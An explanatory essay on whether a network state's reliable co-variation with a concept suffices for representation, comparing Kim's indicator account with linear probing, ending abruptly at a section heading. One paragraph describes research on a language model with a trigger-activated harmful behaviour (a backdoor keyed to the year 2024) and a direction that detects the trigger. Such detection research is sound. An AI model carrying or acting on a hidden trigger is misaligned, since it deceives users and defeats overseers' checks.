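# Whether reliable co-variation with a concept is enough for a model's internal state to represent it

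## What does it mean for a model's internal state to represent a concept?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of intermediate calculations. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, often find that they can use a simple statistical tool to recover a concept from the intermediate results, such as whether the photograph shows a horse or the text is in French. Many of them conclude that the network represents the concept.

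The inference resembles an older view in the philosophy of mind. Jaegwon Kim's textbook *Philosophy of Mind* describes an account on which a state that reliably co-varies with a situation under normal conditions indicates that situation and so represents it. Co-variation here is a statistical dependence, in which the state tends to occur when the situation does and not otherwise. Philosophers have long disputed whether that is enough. In the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, the two speakers treat this problem as basically the same one that interpretability researchers face. Philosophers ask what a collection of atoms represents, and interpretability researchers ask this about the numbers inside a network.

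### Activations, neurons and directions

A network consists of layers. For a photograph, the first layer receives the brightness of every pixel as a long list of numbers and computes a second list from it. The next layer computes a third list from the second, and so on up to the last layer, whose numbers give the answer (in an animal classifier, one score for each kind of animal). In the simplest kind of network every step has the same form:

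h′ = f(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of numbers the layer receives and h′ is the list it produces. W is a table of weights, which set how much each number in h contributes to each number in h′; b is a list of constants; and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts W and b over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. W and b then stay fixed, and only the lists change from one input to the next. The list a layer produces for a given input is called its activation for that input, and each position in the list is called a neuron.

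It is less obvious how these lists relate to concepts. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) illustrates the usual account with a model that classifies cats, dogs and cows. The first layers respond to colours and textures, the middle layers combine these into responses to fur, eyes and ears, and the last layer combines those into animals. Neither the programmers nor the training labels specify fur, so if a response to fur appears, it is because fur helps to tell the classes apart. Räz says this account needs checking. He finds some evidence that networks learn relations between such concepts, but he judges the methods for detecting any particular concept unreliable.

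A network's "state" can mean several things. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes the value of a single neuron, the activation of a layer, and the whole space of activations. A state can also be a direction, which falls between a single neuron and a layer's whole activation. An activation of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and a direction in that space assigns a fixed weight to each number. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the direction is (0, 0.6, 0.8). For a picture whose activation is (0.2, 1.5, 0.9), multiplying position by position and adding gives 0 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.62. For a picture whose activation is (1.4, 0.1, 0.2), the same calculation gives 0.22, so this activation extends much less far along the direction. A single neuron is the special case in which only one position has a nonzero weight, as in (0, 1, 0).

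Researchers turned to directions partly because single neurons often respond to unrelated things; Räz mentions one that responds to both cats and cars. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that many now suppose a large network spreads each concept over many neurons, along directions almost at right angles to one another. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formula for this idea, the Linear Representation Hypothesis. Each concept c has its own vector e(c), and an activation is the sum of the vectors for all the concepts it captures. A photograph of a horse in a meadow would then produce something like e(horse) + e(grass) + e(daylight). If the vectors are nearly at right angles, measuring the activation along the horse direction picks up the first term and almost nothing of the others,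 so a linear tool may be able to read off one concept at a time.

Researchers usually start from examples to find such a direction. In the method developed by Been Kim and her colleagues, the user supplies pictures that fall under a concept and random pictures for comparison. The method finds the flat boundary that best separates the model's activations for the two sets of pictures. The "concept activation vector" is the direction perpendicular to that boundary.

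### Vehicle and content

Suppose that a vision model's activations extend far along a certain direction when a photograph shows a horse, and hardly at all when it does not. Researchers might say that the direction represents horses. Philosophers call the arrangement of numbers inside the model the vehicle of the representation, and the kind of animal outside it the content. Similarly, the lines on a map are a vehicle, and the territory is their content. "The direction" is shorthand for an activation extending far along it, since the direction itself is there whatever the photograph shows.

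The philosopher Iwan Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, recommended the distinction to interpretability researchers because they often use "feature" both for parts of a network and for the things those parts represent. He cites two influential papers as evidence. Olah and colleagues (2020) mostly use the word for parts of the network, describing features as connected by weights and contained in early layers. Yet they also write of neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of a dog. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use the word for things in the picture, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but they also call curve detectors a feature, and these are parts of the model.

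Separating the two senses gives one research question about content, whether a model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things, and another about vehicles, whether a neuron or a direction carries the representation and in which layer. A reader commenting on the post suggested that this may be the lesser of two ambiguities. In that reader's view, the subtler one is between features that researchers identify by their statistics and features that they identify by their effect on the computation.

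A researcher can know exactly which internal state is the vehicle of a representation and still be unsure of its content. Räz discusses a network that Bau and colleagues studied, which had learned to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars. Their method matched one neuron with the concept "airplane". The vehicle is therefore known, but Räz objects that the neuron may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane.

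Some researchers now limit their claims accordingly. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) gave three small language models descriptions of 200 objects without naming them, then searched the models' activations for information about the missing names. The information was present for every model and every type of description, according to a rule fixed in advance, though later checks weakened the result in places. The paper presents this only as a finding about vehicles, the internal states that carry information, and makes no claim about what the activations mean.

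Directions may not be the only vehicles of representation. In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory argues that a network may contain several kinds of vehicle, and distinguishes the contents stored in its weights from the contents of its activations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes cases in which the best candidate for the vehicle is an operation the network performs. Co-variation with the input bears most directly on activations, because the weights stay the same whether a photograph shows a horse or a cow.

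*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge that one can recognise across different contexts. For example, "financial institution" stays much the same from one document to another. People need not have a word for the concept. Following Frege, Räz distinguishes a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning. For a network, he takes grasping the meaning of "cat" to include connecting cats with being animals and usually having fur. The methods he reviews all identify a concept through examples, which cover only part of its extension and leave some of its meaning unspecified.

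### Accuracy conditions

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines representations as parts of a cognitive system that stand for, or are about, other entities. A representation can therefore be right or wrong. For example, a state that stands for there being a horse in front of the camera is right when a horse is there and wrong when none is. Philosophers call the circumstances in which a representation is right its accuracy conditions. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* include a visual experience of a ripe strawberry as red, which is accurate, and a mental image of George Washington with dreadlocks, which is not.

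The concept *horse*, like the word "horse", is neither accurate nor inaccurate on its own. But the state's occurrence on a particular input can be wrong if it amounts to something like "there is a horse here". Talking about features tends to hide this distinction. Williams and colleagues, following David Chalmers, point out that a network's states could represent objects and properties, or entire facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

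Philosophers distinguish the natural meaning of smoke or measles spots from the non-natural meaning of sentences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, smoke in an unspoiled forest means fire in the sense that, given the smoke, there was a fire. If something else produced the smoke, it did not mean fire on that occasion. The smoke was not mistaken, because smoke has no accuracy conditions. Similarly, Colleen's spots mean measles only if she has measles. The sentence "Colleen currently has measles" keeps its meaning even when she is well, and is then false. Philosophers generally group thoughts with sentences, because thoughts can be false too.

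If a network's horse state represents horses, rather than just co-varying with them as smoke does with fire, it ought to be able to be wrong, as a sentence can. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* describes a network that cleans up noisy pictures. When it receives a picture of a cow at night, its horse vector becomes active, and it cleans up the picture as though it showed a horse. Most people would call this a mistake, which assumes that the vector still means *horse* when a cow activates it.

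Some recent work on interpretability defines representation as requiring more than co-variation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses "representation" only for activation patterns that meet criteria of information, use and misrepresentation. It states, "To be able to represent, you must be able to misrepresent." *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* uses the same criteria.

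Statistical dependence alone does not determine whether a state represents something correctly. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, who at first reaches to the left for things on the right. We would naturally say that this person's visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet its states depend on the scene as tightly as anyone else's, because flipping an image loses no information, so a measure of dependence cannot distinguish this person from someone who sees correctly. A theory that starts from co-variation therefore needs something more to explain error, perhaps conditions on when the co-variation must hold.

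Machine-learning papers often use "representation" for whatever list of numbers a layer computes. Baker and colleagues distinguish weaker and stronger senses of the word, and they prefer "internal state" as a neutral term for anything researchers measure inside a system, whether or not it qualifies as a representation. In the loosest sense, every activation is a representation, so the inference from co-variation to representation is trivial. The inference becomes controversial if a representation must be an internal state that stands for something and can therefore be right or wrong about it.

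### The constitutive question and the evidential question

Researchers usually look for co-variation in a network with a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained on the frozen network's activations to predict whether, or how much, a concept applies to the input. If the probe's predictions are also accurate on inputs outside its training set, the concept is decodable from those activations. People can doubt that a successful probe shows representation for two different reasons.

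The constitutive question is what representing consists in, and so whether a state represents horses just by reliably co-varying with them under suitable conditions. Causal theories of mental content try to answer questions of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they aim to explain what gives thoughts their contents in terms of purely physical conditions, without relying on notions such as meaning or aboutness. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a vector in a network represent cats, as opposed to dogs or cat-shaped things. They mention its relations to inputs, outputs, training examples and other vehicles as possible answers. On a co-variation theory, the answer is its relation to inputs, or to the things in the world that give rise to those inputs.

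Such a theory claims that co-variation is sufficient for representation, meaning that every state that co-varies with something in the required way represents it. Co-variation would be necessary if no state represented anything without it. People can think about unicorns even though there are no unicorns for their thoughts to co-vary with. This seems to show that co-variation is not necessary, but it doesn't show that co-variation is insufficient. To refute the sufficiency claim, a critic needs an example of a state that co-varies with something as the theory requires but does not represent it.

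The evidential question belongs to the working researcher. Given that a state has been found to co-vary with horses, how confident should anyone be that it represents them? Fever is not what an infection consists in, yet a doctor who finds a fever has some reason to suspect an infection. How much reason depends on how often fever turns up without one. Bayes' rule makes this exact for networks:

odds of representation after the finding = odds before × P(co-variation, if the state represents) ÷ P(co-variation, if it does not)

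Suppose, with invented numbers, that probes succeed on nine in ten states that represent the concept and on one in ten that do not. A success then multiplies the odds that a state represents the concept by nine. If probes succeed on nine in ten of both, a success doesn't change the odds. The strength of the evidence from a successful probe therefore depends heavily on how often probes succeed where there is independent reason to doubt that the network represents the concept.

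Answering "no" to the constitutive question leaves the evidential one open, because co-variation could fall short of representation and still be excellent evidence of it. Answering "yes" would not make every successful probe conclusive, because an account like Jaegwon Kim's requires the co-variation to hold under normal conditions generally, while a probe's score comes from one set of inputs. For example, a direction might co-vary with the presence of horses across a thousand studio photographs but not in photographs taken in a field.

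## What does Kim's indicator account say?

Kim (1996) discusses what he calls the causal/correlational approach in about three pages of a chapter on mental content in *Philosophy of Mind*, a survey for upper-level undergraduates. He presents it as a promising approach that other philosophers had developed, describes its difficulties, and does not offer a finished theory of his own.

The same chapter discusses interpretation theory, according to which a person's beliefs are, roughly, those an interpreter would assign to make the best sense of what the person says and does. The causal/correlational approach instead explains content by a relation between an internal state and the world that holds whether or not anyone is trying to understand the creature.

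### Flies and schmies

When a frog catches a passing fly with its tongue, we would ordinarily say that the frog saw a fly. Kim then imagines a place much like ours that has no flies. The frogs there eat "schmies", which look and move just like flies but belong to a different kind. When one of these frogs catches a schmy, it does so in the same way, and the same things happen in its brain. This frog saw a schmy, and it would be odd to say that it saw a fly when no fly has ever come near it.

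The two frogs are alike internally, but their states are about different things, so the difference must lie outside them. On the account Kim describes, it lies in what each frog's state regularly co-varies with, which is flies in one frog's environment and schmies in the other's.

The philosopher Dennis Stampe had made a similar point with photographs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, Judy and Trudy are identical twins, so a photograph of Judy looks just as much like Trudy. Resemblance therefore cannot make it a picture of Judy rather than Trudy. It is a picture of Judy, it seems, because she played the right part in producing it.

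If this is right about frogs, it should also hold for networks. Two copies of a horse detector, with identical weights, could receive photographs from different places. One receives them from a country with ordinary horses, and the other from an island whose only large animals look exactly like horses but belong to another species. Their activations could match exactly while their contents differed. To work out what a state represents, someone would then need to know where the inputs came from as well as the weights and activations.

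One could object to the frog case that both frogs see the same thing, a small dark object in flight, and that only people care whether it is a fly. This may well describe the frog better. But it doesn't show that content depends only on what is inside the head, since small dark objects in flight are also outside the frog, and something still has to explain why its state is about them.

Each frog in Kim's example stays where it lives, and the account is harder to apply to a frog that moves. Suppose someone carries one of our frogs to the land of schmies. On its first day there, it could be mistaking a schmy for a fly, or correctly seeing a schmy. A correlation always holds over some range of places and times, and which of the two the frog is doing depends on which range counts.

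### From "indicates" to "represents"

In Kim's next, simpler example, an animal has a type of internal state that occurs when, and only when, a horse is near, so the state indicates the presence of a horse. Kim takes the word "indicates" from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, and it applies to many things that have no mind. For example, the rings in a tree stump indicate the tree's age, because a tree normally adds one ring a year.

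Kim then moves from indicating to representing. If the state indicates that a horse is near, Kim finds it natural to say that it represents a horse as being near, and that this is its content. Critics of the approach dispute this step because tree rings indicate a tree's age, yet few people think that the tree has thoughts about its age.

The qualification "normally" makes the step from indication to representation smaller than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a tree may fail to grow a new ring in a very bad year. A thirteen-year-old tree might therefore have twelve rings. If rings indicate whatever they go with in normal years, this tree's rings falsely indicate that it is twelve years old. Smoke can't falsely indicate fire in this way if it simply entails fire. An indicator in Kim's sense leaves some room for error, because normal conditions fix what it indicates and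 the state can also occur in abnormal conditions. It therefore has something like the accuracy conditions that a representation needs. It is a further question whether this is enough for it to be wrong in the way a belief can be.

The step is attractive because the description of the horse state mentions only a state, horses, and a pattern of occurrence that a biologist could check. *Information and Content*, a survey of theories of this type, explains that many philosophers turn to information because they hope it is acceptable to a naturalist and can explain how thoughts are about things. According to the survey, John McDowell rejects this sort of naturalism, which he calls "bald naturalism".

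### Condition (C)

For beliefs, Kim states the idea as a condition, which he labels (C). In slightly shortened form:

S believes that p just in case, under optimal conditions, S has that belief if and only if p obtains.

Here S is a person or animal, and p is a situation, such as a horse's being in the field. The condition looks circular at first, because belief appears on both sides. It isn't circular if "that belief" picks out a state by something other than its content, for instance by a pattern of activity in the brain. Calling that state M, one can split (C) into two parts:

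M has the content p just in case, under optimal conditions, S is in M if and only if p obtains.

S believes that p just in case S is in a belief state whose content is p.

The first part matters more philosophically because it explains what gives M its content. The second only adds that having a belief is being in a state of the right sort. Separating the two also allows S to have the belief on a foggy evening, when conditions are poor and there may be no horse. S has the belief then because S is in M, and M's content depends on what would happen in good conditions.

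"If and only if" requires that M occur whenever a horse is present (no misses) and only then (no false alarms). A state can meet the first requirement perfectly and still be a poor guide to horses. Suppose horses are present on 100 of 10,000 occasions, and M occurs on all 100 but also on 1 per cent of the other 9,900. Those 99 false alarms mean that a horse is present on only about half of the 199 occasions when M occurs. (C) rules out such a state if conditions were optimal on all these occasions. If the false alarms all came at dusk, and dusk is not optimal, (C) does not rule it out.

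Kim limits (C) to observational beliefs, meaning beliefs about situations that a person can perceive, such as that there is a horse in the field. Someone who stands near the field in daylight with their eyes open will usually come to believe that a horse is there if one is, and not otherwise. The limit excludes beliefs such as that the universe is infinite, or that a certain Roman general had a cold on the morning of a battle, since there are no viewing conditions in which people would come to have these beliefs just because they were true.

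The account fails for mathematical beliefs for another reason. It is always true that there is no largest prime number, so M would have to occur constantly to co-vary with that fact. A state that occurred constantly would co-vary equally well with every other mathematical truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists logical and mathematical relations among the general problems for causal theories.

A defender of (C) could hope to build the contents of other beliefs out of observational ones, but (C) gives no method for doing so. The restriction to observational beliefs matters for neural networks because researchers are often interested in concepts that are far from observational. Looking at a photograph is usually enough to tell whether it shows a horse, but reading a passage of text may not be enough to tell whether its author was lying.

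### What the optimal conditions are for

Without the phrase "under optimal conditions", (C) would be false of nearly everyone, because people miss horses in the dark and mistake bushes for them. Optimal conditions, which Kim also calls normal conditions, include good light and working eyes. This qualification allows a state to have *horse* as its content even though it sometimes occurs without a horse and sometimes fails to occur when one is present.

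The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the example of a mental state that represents dogs to show what such conditions exclude. LSD or electrodes in the brain might trigger the state, but a person's brain normally contains neither. A fox might also trigger it from a mile away or through dense fog, but those aren't normal viewing conditions. So none of these causes contributes to the state's content. The encyclopedia suggests that someone who confuses foxes with dogs even up close and in good light may not have a representation of dogs, only one of members of the dog family. The choice of conditions can therefore determine how specific the content is, as well as whether there is an error.

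Some normal causes still seem irrelevant. The encyclopedia's example is the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which makes people think of dogs when there is no dog nearby. This is a bigger problem for a theory about the idea of a dog than for (C), because hearing the question doesn't make anyone *believe* that a dog is there. Kim keeps memory and conversation out of the correlation by considering only beliefs about the scene in front of the person.

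The same problem arises again with a network. A language model's dog direction might respond to a description of a dog in the room, to a question about dogs and to the sentence "There are no dogs here". A researcher who wants to apply Kim's idea has to decide what the state should co-vary with. This state is a bad indicator that the described scene contains a dog, though it may be an excellent indicator of the text's topic. In that case its content is something like "this is about dogs", which is a different claim.

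The encyclopedia also describes two difficulties with the conditions themselves, both from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. First, if only dogs produce the state under normal conditions, it could mean *dog* or *dog in good light at a suitable distance*, since both fit the facts about normal conditions equally well. Second, even if the state means *dog* when the light is good, its content might change when the light is bad. Kim's condition answers the second difficulty by stipulation: content depends on what happens under optimal conditions, and the state keeps that content elsewhere, but Fodor asks what justifies this.

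The choice of conditions could also make the account circular. If "optimal" meant "such that S's beliefs are true", (C) would explain content in terms of truth, which presupposes content. So a defender has to describe the conditions in other terms, such as the amount of light, the distance and the health of the eye. The Stanford Encyclopedia presents this as a recurring difficulty, because attempts to separate the causes that determine content from other causes risk presupposing meaning.

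### Where the approach comes from

Stampe began the recent discussion with his 1977 paper "Toward a Causal Theory of Linguistic Representation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he was also the first to appeal to normal conditions, which he used in his account of "fidelity conditions".

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) drew on the mathematical theory of information. Dretske held that a signal carries the information that a horse is present only if the probability that a horse is present, given the signal and the background conditions, is exactly 1. One of his reasons was that information should survive being passed on. Suppose that 0.9 were enough, that A makes B 0.9 probable, and that B makes C 0.9 probable. If C never happens without B, and A affects the probability of C only through B, then A makes C only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 probable. A would carry the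 information that B happens, and B would carry the information that C happens, but A would not carry the information that C happens. If both probabilities are 1, the information is not lost.

Dretske's requirement rules out false alarms. A signal that occurred only half the time a horse was present could still carry the information that one was there, provided it never occurred without a horse. Kim's "if and only if" also rules out misses, but (C) requires it to hold only under optimal conditions. Both theories depend heavily on which conditions one may assume, since Dretske's probabilities also presuppose that the channel between the source and the signal is working properly.

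Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) is closest to Kim's wording. Roughly, Stalnaker holds that people believe that p when they are in a state that, under optimal conditions, they would be in only if p, and because p or because of something that entails p. The word "because" makes this a causal condition, whereas (C) requires only a pattern of occurrence. For example, a falling barometer may reliably accompany a coming storm, but low pressure causes both. The barometer therefore indicates a storm if the pattern is enough, but on Stalnaker's condition it indicates low pressure.

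Kim's phrase "causal/correlational" covers both a causal and a correlational version of the account. The difference matters for machine learning, where finding a correlation is much easier than finding out what caused an activation.

Fodor's *Psychosemantics* (1987) kept the causal starting point but stopped relying on normal conditions. Instead, it proposed that some of a state's causal connections depend on others. Kim also acknowledges that his textbook account owes a debt to a critic of the approach, Brian McLaughlin, who wrote "What Is Wrong with Correlational Psychosemantics" (1987).

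Kim kept the chapter on mental content in the second edition (2006). In the third edition (2011), Kim calls the section on the indicator account "The Causal-Correlational Approach: Informational Semantics", using a common name for theories like Dretske's. Error and biological function have their own section after it, "Misrepresentation and the Teleological Approach". The 1996 version is the most useful one to compare with probing because Kim states the indicator idea so briefly there.

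### The objection from other beliefs

Kim raises several objections to the indicator account. A belief that co-varies with horses also co-varies with horse genes, light rays coming from horses and parts of horses. A state that cows sometimes cause may correlate best with the presence of either a horse or a cow of the kind that causes it. Finally, what people believe on seeing something depends on what else they believe. This is the objection from holism, the view that a belief depends on its place among a person's other beliefs.

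Suppose someone has told you that the field ahead is full of cardboard horses. You look over the fence in good light, with healthy eyes, and see a horse shape, but you don't believe that a horse is there. The story was false, and the horse is real. The conditions for seeing were as good as they could be, but you did not have the belief. So even when the belief is about something in plain view, it does not co-vary with the presence of a horse in the way (C) requires.

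A longer list of optimal conditions would not answer this objection. We could add that nobody has told S about cardboard horses, but S might instead have heard about holograms, or about a convincing pair of actors in costume, and no list will cover every such story. Requiring that S have no misleading beliefs about the scene might cover them all, but that requirement mentions beliefs and what they are about, which is what (C) was supposed to explain.

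A second reply is to look for the correlation in a state that comes before belief. You still see a horse shape, whatever you have heard about cardboard horses. Your visual system probably has a state that occurs whether or not you trust your eyes, and the correlation might hold for that state. But cardboard horses would also trigger it. If you meet them in normal conditions, the state indicates horse shapes rather than horses.

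Kim's objection is about beliefs, and an activation in one layer of a network is not obviously a belief. The objection barely applies to a simple image classifier. The classifier's weights are fixed, so the activation at every layer depends only on the pixels, and no one can warn the classifier about cardboard. Its training may have made it quicker or slower to respond to horse shapes, but that influence is the same for every photograph it now receives. Whether a state of the classifier meets Kim's condition therefore depends on which photographs it receives and what they show.

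A language model is different, because earlier text can change how it processes later text. Suppose a model reads that every horse on a film set is cardboard, and then reads about a visitor looking at a brown horse by the gate. A state in an early layer might respond to the word "horse" as it would without the warning, while a state in a later layer might respond less because the model has combined the description with the warning. If the warning was false in the story, the later state would fail to occur even though the visitor was looking at a real horse, just as your belief did at the fence.

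So the objection can apply to a single layer's state, even one that is not a belief, if other information can affect whether the situation produces that state. The objection is least likely to apply to states close to the input, but these are also more likely to respond to a shape or a word than to horses. A state that depends on context may be a better candidate for representing horses, but it will be harder to say under which conditions it has to co-vary with them.

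Holism also doesn't show that co-variation is irrelevant to content. People who have heard nothing about cardboard come to believe that horses are present when they are, and this may still be part of why their beliefs are about horses. But it is hard to state that condition exactly without using the notion of belief. Kim thinks that the objections, taken together, need not be disabling.

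## Is a successful linear probe a test of Kim's condition?

Someone could look in a network for the pattern Kim's condition describes, a state that, in good conditions, occurs when and only when a horse is present. Researchers who train linear probes look for something similar. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the method for image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. A few researchers had begun doing much the same with language a year earlier, according to Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

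### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of an image classifier carries information about horses. She collects several thousand photographs and labels each one y = 1 if it shows a horse and y = 0 if not. She runs every photograph through the network, keeping its weights fixed, and records the layer's activation h. She then works only with the activations and labels.

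A linear probe gives each activation a score:

s = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Both belong to the probe and have no effect on the network. The product w · h is calculated as in the earlier example with three neurons, so the score measures how far the activation extends along the direction w. In that example, the direction was (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the two pictures gave 1.62 and 0.22. With b = −0.9, their scores would be 0.72 and −0.68.

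The usual way to choose w and b is logistic regression. It turns each score into a probability that the photograph shows a horse,

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)),

which gives 0.67 for the first picture and 0.34 for the second. It then looks for the w and b with the smallest average penalty, where the penalty is −log p for a photograph of a horse and −log(1 − p) for any other. If the first picture does show a horse, the penalty is about 0.40. It would have been about 1.09 if the probability had come out at 0.34. As Alain and Bengio point out, this search can't get stuck on a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood, so the result depends on the data and very little on where the search began.

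The researcher then sets a threshold, usually p = 0.5, which is the same as s = 0. The probe predicts a horse for every photograph above the threshold. She then tests the probe on photographs she didn't use to train it.

She needs this last step because activations contain many numbers. If each activation has n numbers, a flat boundary can almost always separate up to n + 1 activations by label, whatever the labels are. Many language models have activations of 4,096 numbers. A probe on one of these models could perfectly fit 4,000 labels chosen by coin toss, but it would be right only about half the time on new inputs.

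There are several ways to report the result. The true-positive rate is the share of horse photographs for which the probe predicts a horse, and the true-negative rate is the share of other photographs for which it predicts none. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right. If π is the proportion of test photographs that show a horse, then

accuracy = π × true-positive rate + (1 − π) × true-negative rate.

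Accuracy can therefore be misleading when a concept is rare. If 1 per cent of the photographs show a horse, a probe that never predicts a horse is 99 per cent accurate but has a true-positive rate of zero.

Some concepts come in degrees, such as the latitude of a city that a text mentions. For these, researchers fit a linear regression and usually report R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

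An R² of 0.9 means the probe's squared errors add up to a tenth of what always guessing the average would give. An R² of 0 means the probe does no better than that.

Alain and Bengio trained probes on many layers of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. A probe on the raw pixels chose the wrong category for 99 per cent of the held-out photographs. The error fell at almost every layer they measured, from 94 per cent at the first to 31 per cent at the last.

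### How the probe corresponds to Kim's condition

Each part of Kim's condition has a rough counterpart in a probing experiment. M is again the internal state, and p the situation.

| Kim's condition | Probing experiment |
|---|---|
| The state M occurs | The activation scores above the threshold along w |
| The situation p obtains | The label says that the concept applies |
| M occurs *when* p obtains (no misses) | True-positive rate |
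| M occurs *only when* p obtains (no false alarms) | True-negative rate |
| Under optimal or normal conditions | On inputs from the same distribution as the test set |
| Without exception | With a success rate that the researcher considers high enough |

A successful probe is therefore evidence for a limited version of Kim's condition, which allows some exceptions and covers only inputs like those in the test set. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, propose a definition of this kind. On their definition, a layer linearly represents a concept if there are some W and b for which

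average over inputs x from D of loss(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε.

D is the distribution of inputs, y(x) is the correct label for x, and the loss measures how wrong the probe's output is. If we set the tolerance ε to zero and let D contain only optimal conditions, this becomes close to Kim's condition. The definition makes explicit that the claim is relative to a model, a layer, a concept and a set of inputs.

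Whether a probe meets the definition depends on the choice of loss and ε. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is the error rate, and suppose ε is 0.05. If a concept applies to 1 per cent of inputs, a probe that always predicts "no" has an error rate of 0.01, so it meets the definition. Every layer of every network would then linearly represent every concept this rare. Lee and colleagues leave the choice of loss open, so a researcher could avoid this result by measuring the error rate separately on inputs where the concept applies and inputs where it doesn't. But the choice of loss would then partly determine what counts as representing.

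### Starting from a concept instead of a state

Kim starts with a state that an animal has and considers what it co-varies with, whereas a researcher who trains a probe starts with a concept and searches every direction in a layer for one that co-varies with it. If the researcher chooses a slightly wrong concept, the search can miss a state the model has. Lee and colleagues give an example from OthelloGPT, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues labelled the same pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 per cent.

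The search can also find just one of many directions that would work equally well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a language model with a harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as the year 2024. They took the model's average activation when it answered "yes" to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, and subtracted its average activation when it answered "no". Along the resulting direction, a random prompt with the trigger would score higher than a random ordinary one more than 99 per cent of the time. They suggested that the two groups of activations were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. If so, the success of one direction doesn't make it *the* state that indicates the trigger.

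Even when a probe has a single best direction, that direction may differ from the one the network uses to encode the concept. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with the concepts *cat* and *happy*. Suppose that a layer has two neurons, and that the network adds (1, 0) to the activation for a text about cats and (1, 1) for a happy text. A probe with the weights (1, −1) detects cats perfectly: it gives 1 for a cat text, 0 for a happy text and 1 for a happy cat text, whose activation is (2, 1). A probe with the weights (1, 0) would do worse, because it also gives 1 for a happy text. The direction that best separates cat texts from the others is therefore (1, −1), although the network encodes *cat* along (1, 0). Someone who wants to identify the vehicle of the representation would get a different answer from each direction.

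### Choosing the conditions

Kim's optimal conditions concern the animal's situation, and whether they hold doesn't depend on anyone studying the animal. But a researcher chooses her test set, often because the photographs are easy to collect or label. The photographs may be easier or harder than the network's normal inputs.

Lee and colleagues mention an older result that shows how much the choice of test examples can matter. Researchers tested GloVe, which assigns each word a list of numbers, on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", answering each one by adding and subtracting the lists. This gave the right answer 75 per cent of the time on one collection of analogies and less than 30 per cent on a larger one. If such regularities are evidence of representation, what GloVe represents seems to depend on the collection used, unless there is a reason to treat one of them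 as normal.

Kim's condition also allows no exceptions within the optimal conditions, and few published probes come close to that. Belinkov considers a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether this is high or low. Researchers answer by comparing it with other scores, such as the score from always predicting the most common label or the score people get on the same task. These comparisons can show that a layer makes a concept easier to decode than some alternative does. But a probe could easily beat every baseline and still be wrong about one input in eight.

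A defender of Kim's condition might reply that the errors occur in abnormal conditions, such as when photographs are dark or blurred, and this could well be true of many errors. But here too the researcher would have to describe the conditions without mentioning the errors, and check that errors become rare once she excludes the dark and blurred photographs.

Some errors may also come from the labels. If 3 per cent of the test photographs have the wrong label, a probe that tracked horses perfectly would score only 97 per cent.

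### A probe for future moves

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, went through these steps to find out whether a network plans ahead when it plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. One concept they chose was the direction in which the player will next push a box off a given square: up, down, left, right or never. They could label a square only after watching the whole game.

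The network keeps 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers. The smallest probes computed a score for each of the five answers from those 32 numbers, so they had 160 weights. Bush and colleagues trained them on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 games with different puzzles. They also trained probes on the raw board contents to measure how well a probe could predict the answers without the network's activations. The probes on the activations did far better, and Bush and colleagues concluded that the network linearly represents the concept. Later in the paper, they changed the activations to test whether the player's moves changed too.

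This study fits a correlational version of Kim's account better than a causal one. A horse in a field can cause the state that indicates it, but a push ten moves in the future can't cause an activation now. Any causal connection probably runs from the activation to the push, or from the layout of the board to both. Stalnaker's condition is that people are in a state because p or because of something that entails p. The layout, as a common cause, might still meet that condition if it determined which push would follow. A purely correlational condition requires only that the activation and the push co-vary.

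Most squares in a Sokoban game never have a box pushed off them, so a probe could reach high accuracy by predicting "never" everywhere. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, a score that gives each of the five answers equal weight. For each answer, it combines the share of squares with that answer that the probe finds with the share of the probe's predictions of that answer that are right. The second share depends heavily on how common the answer is.

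### Reliable indicators of rare things

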